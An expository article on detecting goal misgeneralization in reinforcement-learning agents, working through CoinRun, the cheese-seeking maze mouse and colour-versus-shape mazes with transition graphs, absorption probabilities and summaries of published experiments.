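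The coin is the most common ending in the test levels, so a tester who took the largest attractor for the agent's goal could still conclude that the agent seeks the coin and sometimes fails. To check, the tester can hide the coin from the agent, keep its position in the log, and still end the episode on contact. If the number of episodes ending at the coin fell only from 590 to 570, nearly all of the contacts would be accidental. For an agent that seeks the coin, the number might fall from 940 to 570.

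The "stuck" state is also ambiguous. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the standard agent stayed at the left, away from a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode, so the monsters no longer matter after that, but they still matter to an agent that is trying to get past them. A tester who counted every stuck episode as a capability failure would therefore miss some failures caused by the wrong goal.

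Langosco and colleagues' slides include a clearer capability failure, where they changed the contrast of the images the agent received. An agent that can't make out its surroundings would probably end up dead or stuck much more often, and at the end wall less often.

The graph also depends on how the agent picks its actions. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested six trained networks on new CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place. Their average scores correspond to collecting the coin in 57% of levels when they sampled their actions and 36% when they always took the most likely one. Random play collected it in 33% of levels, which was not significantly different from 36%.

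The same networks would therefore look fairly capable in one graph and incompetent in the other. Keshari trained them for only 8 million steps, so the difference may be smaller for an agent trained as long as Langosco and colleagues'. Also, if random moves finish a third of these easy levels, reaching the end wall is not by itself strong evidence of skill.

### Running through the end wall

The graph of the test levels suggests that the agent's goal is to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this explanation against a simpler one, that the agent just moves right.

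The agent has two parts that share image-processing layers. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but after training the actor chooses actions without the critic.

Langosco and colleagues first looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most. The end wall stood out in these maps at least as much as the coin, but they caution that such maps are hard to interpret.

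The critic's estimates alone would suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. An actor with that goal would stop at the wall or come back after passing it. But in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept going right. In the episode they plot, the agent kept running even though the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

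The agent passed through the wall in all 114 episodes. If the episodes are independent, we can be 95% confident that it does so at least 97% of the time. This rules out the wall as the actor's destination. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value the wall, and that neither learned to value the coin.

The result also explains why the original graph was misleading. Its transition probabilities depend on the rules of the game as well as on the policy. When the wall is solid, an agent that keeps moving right stays in place because the rules block it. Making the wall permeable changes the rules but not the trained policy, and the attractor disappears. The attractor in the original graph marked where the agent stops, which need not be what it seeks. Logging the actions wouldn't have shown whether the agent was seeking the wall or just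 moving right, because an agent with either aim could push right against a solid wall.

The difference between actor and critic also matters for any method that uses the critic to predict attractors or group states, because the critic doesn't control the agent's behavior. Dash's gridworld agents could get trapped at a peak in the learned values, but the CoinRun agent runs past one.

"Move right" may be a reflex rather than a goal. Armstrong and colleagues' script also moves right, and nobody would say it has a goal. Whether the trained agent has one depends on how flexibly it gets past obstacles on levels it hasn't seen, and the evidence for that flexibility is mostly descriptions and recordings of its play. Comparing how often the agent and the script reach the end wall would be more convincing, but Armstrong and colleagues compare only how often each collects the coin.

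### What the agent registers about the coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent whenever it was uncertain about its next action. Across 1,000 test levels, the CoinRun agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely near the misplaced coin. Asking when uncertain raised the score, but asking at random moments raised it more, probably because the help came before the agent had passed the coin.

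This is consistent with training, where episodes ended at the wall. The agent learned to reach the wall but had almost no practice acting once there. A long stay at the wall is therefore weak evidence that being there is the agent's goal, even though it accounts for most of the dwell time in a graph.

To find out whether the agent's network detects the coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first, which received the game's images, called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received only the original agent's internal features, called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second network tended to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay.

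Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the second network may have relied on ledges as a good enough guide and ignored a weak trace of the coin. If they are right, the agent treats a level with a coin in the middle much like a level without one, rather than detecting the coin and rejecting it.

### Graph or plain count?

For the five-state graph, the absorption probabilities are the same as a plain count of outcomes. Let $c_m$ be the number of recorded steps that begin in "moving", $c_{mm}$ the number that also end there, and $c_{mj}$ the number that lead to ending $j$. If the agent never resumes moving after it reaches an ending, the estimated probability of ending in $j$ is

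$$\hat b_j=\frac{c_{mj}/c_m}{1-c_{mm}/c_m}=\frac{c_{mj}}{c_m-c_{mm}}$$

The denominator is the number of steps that leave "moving". Each episode has exactly one such step, so $\hat b_j$ is the share of episodes that end in $j$. In the invented test levels, 590 of 1,000 episodes end at the coin, so the graph's estimate for the coin is 0.59.

The main experiments on CoinRun relied on simple measures like this: how often the agent reached the end without the coin, how much reward it earned with the coin hidden, and how often it ran through the wall. Brown and Young did the same on a larger scale in their mazes, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects and recording which object the agent reached first, if either. Counting outcomes requires no Markov assumption, and the CoinRun results were informative because the level was changed, not because of how the outcome was recorded.

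A graph becomes more useful when the tester splits "moving" into two states, before and after the agent passes the coin. These two invented agents have identical outcomes over 1,000 episodes:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the coin before passing it | 580 | 190 |
| Dies or gets stuck before passing it | 20 | 10 |
| Passes the coin | 400 | 800 |
| – then turns back and gets it | 10 | 400 |
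| – then ends at the wall | 370 | 370 |
| – then dies or gets stuck | 20 | 30 |

Each agent collects 590 coins, ends at the wall 370 times, and dies or gets stuck 40 times. Agent A has the wrong goal. It almost never turns back, as expected of an agent that moves right and hits coins by accident. Agent B turns back and gets the coin half the time, so it evidently seeks the coin but lacks skill, often overshooting and not always managing to return. Armstrong and colleagues show a real difference of this kind in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

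The split also helps predict what would happen on other levels. Suppose deployment levels have coins in less convenient places, so each agent reaches the coin half as often before passing it. If the other early failures and the probabilities after passing stay the same, agent A would collect the coin in about 31% of levels and agent B in about 54%. The original count gives no reason to expect any difference between them. The assumption may not hold, though, because a coin on a high ledge might also be harder to go back for.

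In a game with one coin and one wall, a tester could get the same information more easily by adding "passed the coin and turned back" to the list of outcomes than by building a graph. A graph is worth the extra work when the agent's path can divide in many places and the tester doesn't know in advance which ones matter.

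## Maze: going to the corner where the cheese used to be

A graph is more useful in a maze than in CoinRun because the agent's path can fork in many places. Langosco and colleagues trained their cheese-seeking mouse in Procgen's Maze. Procgen levels generally have too many states for an exact graph, but Maze levels don't, because the only thing that changes within a level is the mouse's position.

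### Training regions of different sizes

The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the lower left corner. Its network takes an image of the whole maze as input and outputs one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of networks that differed in where the cheese could be during training. For the first, it was always in the upper right corner square. For the others, it was in a random place within a square region around that corner, up to 16 squares on a side. They then tested all of them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Networks trained with larger regions did better, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt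 the task, with the cheese in the upper left corner, to study regret-based training.)

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 15 of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The two with the smallest training regions never pursued cheese outside the upper right 5×5 squares. The researchers focused on the network with the 5×5 training region, which sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) had described much of this work in an online post with the same title.

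In a comment under the post, Turner points out that the goal "go to the upper right 5×5 squares" would not earn full reward in training, because a mouse that stops there can still miss the cheese. The network must therefore have learned something about finding cheese, at least near the corner. In a sample of 10,000 mazes, it found the cheese whenever the cheese was inside the training region, and less often the farther the cheese was from the corner. A general lack of maze-solving skill can't explain that pattern.

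### Plots that contain the transition graph

To see what the mouse would do everywhere in a maze, the researchers placed it on each open square in turn, ran the network and drew the action probabilities as arrows. They call the result a vector field. One version has a separate arrow for each direction. The other has a single net arrow per square, with components

$$x=\pi(\text{right}\mid s)-\pi(\text{left}\mid s),\qquad y=\pi(\text{up}\mid s)-\pi(\text{down}\mid s)$$

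The probabilities behind these arrows give the whole Markov chain of the maze, with moves into walls counted as staying in place.

The graph is exact and includes squares that the mouse would almost never visit from its usual start. Computing it for a 25×25 maze takes only 337 runs of the network, one for each of the 169 cells and the 168 passages that join them.

A net arrow can't represent all the information in the five action probabilities. They add up to 1, which leaves four independent numbers, and an arrow can represent only two. If an arrow has zero length, the mouse may be certain to stay put, which makes the state absorbing, or it may keep moving, going left or right with equal probability. A tester should therefore save the probabilities and use the picture only as a guide.

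### Reading one plot

This invented maze has seven squares. The start S leads to a fork F, where one branch goes through passage K to the upper right corner C and the other goes through squares A and B to the cheese. The last column gives the chance that the mouse reaches the cheese before the corner.

| From | Next square | Cheese before corner |
|---|---|---|
| S | F 0.9, stay 0.1 | 0.03 |
| F | K 0.7, A 0.2, S 0.05, stay 0.05 | 0.03 |
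| K | C 0.9, F 0.05, stay 0.05 | 0.002 |
| A | F 0.8, B 0.1, stay 0.1 | 0.13 |
| B | cheese 0.9, A 0.05, stay 0.05 | 0.95 |
| C | stay 0.99, K 0.01 | 0 |

The tester marks the cheese as a state where the rules end the episode, then follows the most likely move from every other square. The paths from S, A and F lead through K to the corner, where the mouse stays, while the path from B leads to the cheese. The corner's basin is {S, F, A, K, C}, and the cheese's basin is only B and the cheese itself. The boundary runs between A and B, so a mouse two squares from the cheese usually turns back.

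The tester then adds back the less likely moves to get the last column. From its starting position, the mouse reaches the cheese before the corner only 3% of the time. It occasionally steps out of the corner, so its chance of finding the cheese within a 500-step episode is slightly higher, about 4%.

The published plots show the same pattern. In one maze, the mouse heads for the upper right corner even from three squares above the cheese. For each maze, the graph shows how close the mouse has to be to the cheese before it goes there. Counting outcomes from the usual start would show only that the mouse missed the cheese.

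Turner and colleagues used the plots mainly to see how changing the network affected the mouse. A reader of their post suggested calculating the stationary distribution of the policy's Markov chain, which is the long-run share of time spent in each state. This can be done by multiplying the transition matrix by itself a few times, and it would give more weight to changes on squares the mouse often visits. But with a softmax policy, the stationary distribution puts all its weight on the cheese, so the tester should stop multiplying at the episode's length. Squaring the matrix nine times gives the probabilities after 512 steps, close to the 500-step limit.

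Mini and colleagues measured how strongly the mouse tends toward each square with a quantity they call the normalized path probability. If the direct path from the start to a square takes $t$ steps, it is

$$\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The normalized path probability is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path. It allows a fair comparison of near and distant squares, but it can hide a low probability at an important fork. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the mouse takes the right action with probability 0.95 at every step except one fork, where the probability is 0.2. The normalized path probability is still 0.88. The probability of reaching a square within the time limit is a better measure for finding attractors.

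### Decision squares

The decision square is where the path to the cheese and the path to the upper right corner split. In the invented maze, it is F. Each maze has at most one because the mazes have no loops. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and a mouse heading for the corner collects the cheese anyway. A tester therefore needs mazes with a decision square to tell whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner.

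Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the upper right 5×5 squares, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. "Goes to the corner" therefore describes this network poorly, although it fits the network trained with cheese only in the corner square.

The researchers then tried to predict which mazes the mouse would fail in, using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. They tried eleven features, nearly all of them distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner, measured in steps through the maze or in a straight line. Six of them, each used alone, predicted better than always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese, and in each case a greater distance made success less likely.

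These distances overlap heavily. For example, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance. With features like these, a regression can give one of them a large effect that really belongs to another, or even reverse its direction. The researchers therefore repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the features whose effect never changed direction. Three survived, and together they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes:

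| Distance | Accuracy on its own | Accuracy of the other two without it | Networks where greater distance lowered the chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |

The last column covers the networks with training regions from 3×3 to 15×15, each tested on about 550 mazes. Even the network with the 15×15 region was less likely to reach cheese far from the corner.

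The evidence for the third distance is weak, since it did not improve the prediction in some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 mazes. The evidence for the second distance is stronger because the researchers also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the walk from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. These edits show the mouse's choice at the fork directly, whereas the regression predicts whether it reached the cheese, and a mouse that samples its actions has more chances to stray on a longer walk.

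The strongest predictor of whether the mouse goes to the cheese is the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. This is strange, because an agent that simply preferred earlier rewards would respond to the number of steps to the cheese instead. In one maze the mouse made a detour of four squares for the cheese, but in another, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it wouldn't make a detour of two.

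### A predictor that turned out to be an artifact

Turner and colleagues initially reported four predictors, the fourth being the straight-line distance from the decision square to the upper right 5×5 squares. The farther the mouse was from this corner region, the more likely it seemed to choose the cheese. The team had expected the opposite and wrote that the result confused them. One reader offered the sensible explanation that a distant corner takes more effort to reach. Another warned that even the sign of an effect can be misleading when features are correlated.

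The later analysis supported the second reader's view. On its own, this distance correctly predicted the outcome in 70.8% of mazes, slightly worse than always guessing "reaches the cheese". The researchers concluded that the effect was probably a statistical artifact.

A tester could easily make the same mistake by calculating absorption probabilities for thousands of levels and then looking for features that explain them. The safest check is to edit a level so that only the suspected feature changes, then recompute the graph.

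The regression also indicates that if deployment mazes were larger, with cheese farther from the corner, the mouse would probably reach the cheese in far fewer than 71% of them. A graph pooled over all mazes would not show this.

### Exceptions that were part of the pattern

The researchers first thought the mouse had two goals, the cheese and the upper right corner, and they treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later corrected this in their post. In one of the mazes they used most often, the mouse settles far below the upper right 5×5 squares, and they found that it did much the same in several others. They still believe the mouse has some kind of upper-right goal, but they say its goals are richer than those two.

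A tester could easily repeat their mistake with a transition graph. Suppose the tester labels the squares "cheese", "upper right" and "elsewhere" before looking at any paths. If 5% of paths end "elsewhere", the tester may dismiss them as noise. If the tester lists the coordinates of every attractor before labeling the squares, the list will show where the unexpected endings are, and the tester can check whether they have something in common.

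Calling an attractor "the corner" also goes beyond what the graph shows. A mouse that stops below the corner may have a different destination, may have followed a rule such as "go up and right where possible" into a dead end, or may have lost its way. To separate these explanations, the tester could open or close passages near the attractor and see where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues report that the mouse was more strongly attracted to the corner when they edited mazes to open a path to the extreme upper right. This suggests that the layout near the corner helps determine where the mouse stops.

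Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different situations. This fits "shard theory", the hypothesis that guided their project. The mouse's behavior rules out the cheese or the corner as its only goal, but it could still come from a single, more complicated preference that combines the cheese's position with progress toward the upper right.

### Evidence from inside the network

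The researchers also looked for the source of this behavior in the network. One layer, about halfway through, has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze image. They inspected these channels by eye and found eleven with high values at the cheese's position, wherever they put the cheese.

To test whether these channels carry the cheese's position, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behavior largely through the cheese's position, though the 11% means they also carry some other information.

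The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single number in one channel to a high value, which often made it go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the upper right corner. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better, with an average normalized path probability of 0.695 in 13×13 mazes, compared with 0.647 for one channel. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also use the cheese's position in ways the researchers didn't find.

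In another experiment, they recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the same maze, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activity as the mouse moved. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the difference instead had almost no effect. Subtracting it probably keeps information about the cheese from reaching the rest of the network, while adding it only repeats information the network already has.

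A reader of Turner and colleagues' post objected that a channel tracking the cheese might represent where the network "believes" the cheese is, rather than a motivation to get it. Turner replied that a motivation has to be made of simpler parts like this one. Either way, the channels show that the network detects the cheese. Trinh and colleagues concluded that their CoinRun agent does not detect the coin. Training could explain the difference, because the mouse had to find cheese within a 5×5 region, while the coin was always at the end of the level.

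Later work on the same network traced part of the misgeneralization to channels near its output. In training-like mazes, a high total in one of these channels almost always meant the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was outside the training region, a high total still made the mouse go up about 95% of the time, but up was usually the way to the corner. Setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the lower right corner. This confirms that the channel affects the mouse's choices, but the test was favorable because a weaker tendency to go up helps when the cheese is at the bottom.

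Specialized channels like these may not exist in other agents. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found none in an agent that collects several kinds of objects. Instead, strongly negative values marked regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected the objects there.

A transition graph alone could have shown most of the behavioral findings: the two main attractors, the unexpected endings, the distance at which the mouse turns toward the cheese, and the effect of moving or removing the cheese. It could not have revealed the channels or shown that a mouse walking away from distant cheese still detects it. Two mice could have identical graphs even if one failed to detect the cheese and the other detected it but went to the corner anyway. To choose a remedy, the developer would need to know which kind of mouse they had, because better vision would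 help only the first.

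## Mazes with two objects: choosing by colour or by shape

The mouse's proxy goal was a place, but an agent can also learn the wrong visual feature of its target, because most targets have several features that always occur together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen mazes to reach a randomly placed yellow line. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match the color or the shape but not both.

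The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials (95% confidence interval roughly 82% to 94%), not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, used different objects. Its agent trained on a yellow gem and, when offered a yellow star and a red gem, almost always went to the star. In both experiments, the agent usually chose by color rather than shape.

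### Preference as an absorption probability

To represent this choice in a transition graph, the tester treats both objects as absorbing states, even if the game lets the agent keep walking after touching one. The absorption probability for the gem is the chance that the agent reaches the gem before the line. This probability depends on the policy, which it would not if there were only one possible ending. A time limit adds a third outcome, in which the agent reaches neither object, and the tester should report it separately.

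The absorption probability also depends on where the objects are. In this invented example, the agent stands in a corridor with one object on each side. At each step it moves toward the gem with probability $p$ and toward the line otherwise. If the gem is $a$ squares away, the line is $b$ squares away and $r=(1-p)/p$, then

$$P(\text{gem first})=\frac{1-r^{\,b}}{1-r^{\,a+b}}$$

For an indifferent agent, with $p=0.5$, this becomes $b/(a+b)$.

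| Chance that a step is toward the gem | Gem 2 squares away, line 6 | Gem 6 squares away, line 2 | Both 4 squares away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The indifferent agent reaches a nearby gem first 75% of the time, while the agent that prefers gems reaches a distant one first only 58% of the time. A tester who compared those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the indifferent agent has the stronger preference for gems.

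Running each level twice, with the objects' positions swapped, removes the bias. The indifferent agent then averages 0.50 and the other agent 0.76. The plain average understates the other agent's preference, which is 0.84 at equal distances. Averaging the logarithms of the odds corrects this. The odds are about 18.7 to 1 with the gem near and 1.37 to 1 with it far, and the square root of their product is 5.06, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The correction is exact in this corridor but would only be approximate in most mazes.

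The maze's layout can bias the choice even when the distances stay the same. Suppose the indifferent agent picks at random among the open directions at each step. Adding a second six-square route from its starting square to the farther object raises its chance of reaching that object first from 0.25 to 0.40. Swapping the objects corrects for this too, because each object is at the end of the two routes once.

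Swapping doesn't help if one object blocks the only path to the other, because the agent reaches the blocking object first whatever it prefers, and the two runs average to 50%. The tester should drop these levels, including those where the gem blocks the path to the line, which would otherwise count as choices of the gem. An agent that always takes the right-hand branch would also average 50%. Its separate results, 100% and 0%, would show that it is following a location proxy, so the tester should keep both results as well as the average.

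An average near 50% can also hide choices that are consistent within each maze. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no apparent reason. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. An agent that always chooses the gem in half of the mazes and the line in the rest would look indifferent in a graph pooled over all the mazes.

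### Lines that the agent could not see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the yellow-line experiment and found a flaw in it. The game shrinks each image from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent receives it. This made the line invisible in about half of 100 sampled levels and the gem invisible in about 20%.

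Suppose an agent has no color preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. It would choose the gem in about 65% of levels, because the gem is visible more often. The observed 89% is well above that, so the agent probably did prefer yellow, but the strength of the preference is uncertain. A transition graph wouldn't reveal the difference in visibility, because the simulator logs the line's position whether or not the agent can see it. The tester needs to check the images the agent receives.

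### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version. Every maze is 5×5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach either object without crossing the other. The objects have pure colours and stay visible, and reaching either one ends the episode. Training an agent takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they were able to train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

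They measured skill by the average length of an episode, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. To find out how often an agent touches an object by accident, they paired a yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80%, not 100%, as a full preference. If an agent aims for the gem in a share $c$ of episodes and touches the other object first by accident in 20% of all episodes, the tester will observe

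$$0.8c+0.2(1-c)=0.2+0.6c$$

An observed 65% would then mean that the agent aimed for the gem 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and its training levels. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

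The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from the red grid alone, the green grid alone or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that agents relying on the red grid chose the gem because a green line barely appears in it, while agents relying on the green grid chose the green line. Training rewarded either solution equally, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

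The researchers tested this explanation with 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split about evenly. An agent's choice in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which supports the explanation but leaves 44% of the variation unexplained.

Another result counts against it. The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where the line is visible only in the red grid, and expected no misgeneralization. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that grid, so the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. But about half pursued the gem, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

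If the graph shows an agent going to the green line instead of the yellow gem, the agent may be choosing by shape or by colour. To find out which, the tester needs pairs that differ in only one feature, such as a green line with a green gem, and a green line with a red line.

### What one agent's graph reveals about the next

The confidence interval of 82% to 94% for the original agent accounts only for chance variation in the test mazes, not for how much the result would change if someone trained the agent again. Suppose half of the agents from a training procedure choose the gem 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A tester who ran one of them for 10,000 episodes could measure its preference to within a percentage point but would still have little basis for predicting the next agent's.

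A transition graph is therefore evidence about one set of trained weights. A developer who retrains the agent has to rebuild the graph, even if the training scores are identical. A claim about the training procedure requires many trained agents, each counting as one observation. If 20 retrained agents all prefer the gem, the share of future agents that don't prefer it could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

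Rare preferences are even harder to catch. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line on black, only one was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If that is the true rate, a developer would have to train about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. That is impractical for an expensive system, so developers would do better to test the agent they plan to deploy.

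Recent results for language models follow the same pattern. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. Across runs, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same behavior. When Feng and colleagues kept the seed and changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, tiny rounding differences made the rate of admitted failures vary between 19% and 85%. Repeating a run with exactly the same setup reproduced the result in all five attempts. A developer who retrains with the same seed on different hardware should therefore test the agent again.

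### Ranking 24 objects

Brown and Young tested a wider range of choices. They trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Some agents trained on a single goal, others trained on a second goal after the first, and some also had a distractor in the maze that earned no reward. The test objects came in four colors and six shapes, which gives 24 objects and 276 pairs. One color and two of the shapes never appeared on a training goal. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600 test episodes, for a total of about 8.2 million across all agents.

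The share of episodes in which an agent reached a given object first is an estimate of the absorption probability for that object within the time limit. Each estimate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

Nothing in training required the 276 results to be consistent with each other. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

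This is a strong assumption because the scores fix the strength of every preference as well as its direction. If an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case. Multiplying them gives 16 to 1, so the agent must choose A over C 94% of the time.

They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. A tester can therefore use 24 scores to summarize 276 pairs fairly well and to predict untested choices. Such a consistent ranking is also evidence that the agents are not merely incompetent.

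Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, possibly because the maze walls are black too. In one exception, an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, whereas an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The two studies used different networks, objects and image sizes, so a tester can't treat either result as a general rule about which feature an agent will learn.

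Goals from early training often persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue objects and diamonds. Scores from the second stage of training wouldn't reveal this if the blue diamond never appeared in that stage. A tester should therefore include objects from every earlier stage of training in the test pairs.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

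### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences without observing the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

Each object $x$ has a list of features $\phi_x$, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The ten numbers form a vector $w$, and a matrix $S$ describes how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much learning one affects another. The value of an object is

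$$v_x=\phi_x\cdot Sw$$

When the maze contains objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance that the agent reaches $a$ first is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a training stage with a single object, the method adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase $p+\tau h(p)$. Here $p$ is the chance of reaching the training object, and $h(p)$ is its entropy, which is highest when $p$ is one half. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The steps stop having any effect when the object's value reaches $1/\tau$, so the whole stage amounts to one update:

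$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

This is the smallest change to $w$ that gives the training object its full value. The next stage starts from the $w$ that the previous one produced.

A simplified example shows why old goals persist. Suppose the agent learns every feature equally fast, no feature affects another, all values start at zero, and the full value of an object is 2.

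| Training so far | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first history, the second stage changes only the values of red and cross, so the agent ends up valuing the blue diamond as much as the red cross. In the second history, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The old goal, the red diamond, is then worth 2.5 and the new goal, the red cross, is worth 2, so the model predicts that the agent prefers the goal it no longer trains on.

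Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to the choices of all the agents, which took 57 numbers in total. With their published values, the update rule predicts that an agent trained only on a red cross and then offered a blue cross and a red diamond would go to the blue cross 56% of the time, to the red diamond 12% of the time and to neither 32% of the time.

The error is how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. The method's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092. Taking that as the limit, the method achieved nearly four fifths of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. It did almost as well on training histories it hadn't been fitted to, with an error of 0.153. Using only the last stage of training raised the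 error from 0.151 to 0.204, but ignoring the order of the stages raised it only to 0.153.

The method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs when "neither" counted as an outcome, and in 79.03% when it did not. The lower figure is more relevant to choosing between two objects. The method is most useful for deciding which pairs to test first, and testers should then check its predictions against a graph of the actual agent. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much agents with the same history differ. They also used only one type of network in one kind of maze, and a developer with a different task would need to train many agents to refit the method.

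### When nobody said whether color or shape mattered

In the cheese and coin experiments, the reward function still identified the right target after the researchers moved it, but in the two-object maze it doesn't. A reward for reaching a yellow line doesn't specify the value of a yellow gem or a red line, so the agent's choice between them can't be scored until someone assigns them rewards. Koch and colleagues therefore call their agent's choice of the yellow star undesirable only if the agent is supposed to collect gems.

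The designer of the yellow-line agent might have meant any of these:

- **Anything yellow.** The agent that chooses the gem is right.
- **Any line.** The same agent has misgeneralized, provided it could see the line.
- **Only yellow lines.** Both objects are wrong, and the agent should leave them alone.
- **Either one.** The designer doesn't care, and no choice is a mistake.

The transition graph is identical in all four cases. It shows that the agent reaches the gem first 89% of the time, but only the designer can decide whether that is a failure. The designer should decide before seeing the graph, because afterward it's tempting to conclude that the agent's choice was the intended one all along.

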